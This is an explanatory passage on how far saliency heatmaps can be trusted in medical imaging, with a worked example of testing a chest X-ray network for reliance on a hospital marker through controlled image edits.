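*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a version of the insertion test, in which a higher score is better, on chest X-rays. Guided integrated gradients scored 0.735, while Grad-CAM scored 0.594, which was lower than the 0.683 for a random order. The paper advises caution with this measure because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused and easier to explain. The measure may be unsuitable, but a focused map can still be wrong, so how the maps look is a poor reason to reject the result.

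### Three uses with different evidence

The evidence that maps help is strongest for developers looking for faults. They can draw hundreds of maps, search the training data and edit images, as the teams did in the horse and COVID-19 cases. Maps work best when the shortcut is visible and some of the inspected images contain it. Maps can also produce false alarms, and a model can still have a fault when none of the inspected maps looks suspicious, as the aeroplane padding shows.

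The evidence is much weaker for a doctor or loan officer checking a single decision. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes Saporta's team as saying that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. A doctor has good reason to look at a case again if the map highlights a hospital tag, but a highlighted lung is a poor reason to accept the diagnosis, because the network may have misread the lung. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason not to use integrated gradients or SHAP to infer how changing the input would affect the output.

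None of the experiments above tested whether a heatmap helps a patient or a rejected applicant. A map may reassure them whether or not the decision was right. A patient deciding how far to trust a diagnosis would learn more from how often the model is right for similar patients.

### From a map to a test

For a developer, the best use of heatmaps is to suggest what to edit. Suppose a network detects pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, and hospital A treats most of the severe cases. The developer draws maps for 100 X-rays, including some that the network got wrong, and sees strong colour on hospital A's metal marker in many of them. The procedure is then:

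1. Write down a precise hypothesis: hospital A's marker raises the pneumonia score.
2. Choose new images that played no part in forming the hypothesis, such as 200 X-rays of healthy lungs from hospital B that the network classifies correctly.
3. Replace hospital B's marker with hospital A's in every image and run the network again.
4. Make control edits that involve the same amount of cutting and pasting but don't introduce hospital A's marker.
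5. Compare the changes in the score and count how many answers switch to "pneumonia".

The results might look like this:

| Edit to each of the 200 X-rays | Average change in log odds | Answers that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's marker | +2.4 | 70 |
| A different marker from hospital B | +0.1 | 4 |
| A random patch of the same size | +0.2 | 6 |

Hospital A's marker changes 35 per cent of the answers, and pasting in another marker from hospital B changes only 2 per cent. With 200 images, the margin of error on the 35 per cent is about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The network uses the marker for some decisions but not all. Under Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 10 and 85 per cent, it would count as neither normal nor fully reliant on the shortcut.

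The change in log odds shows effects that don't appear in the count. An increase of 2.4 raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.55, which changes the answer if the cut-off is 0.5. The same increase raises a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.10, so the answer stays the same even though the marker has raised the predicted probability of pneumonia about tenfold.

The developer should also try the reverse edit, replacing hospital A's marker with hospital B's on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. If the network then misses many of these cases, it has been relying on the marker to detect them. Covering the infected part of the lung with healthy tissue from another X-ray would show whether the network also uses signs of the disease.

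If the edits have no effect, the map may have highlighted a marker the network doesn't use, or the network may have another way to recognise the hospital. For example, the image borders might also differ between hospitals, so that either clue is enough by itself. Changing the marker and the borders together would test this second explanation.

If the marker does matter, the developer can cover it in all the training images, retrain the network and repeat the test. It is worth drawing new maps then, because the retrained network may have switched to another shortcut, such as the position of the shoulders. Some possible shortcuts, such as blur or overall brightness, may never stand out on a map, so the developer should test for them even if no map suggests them.
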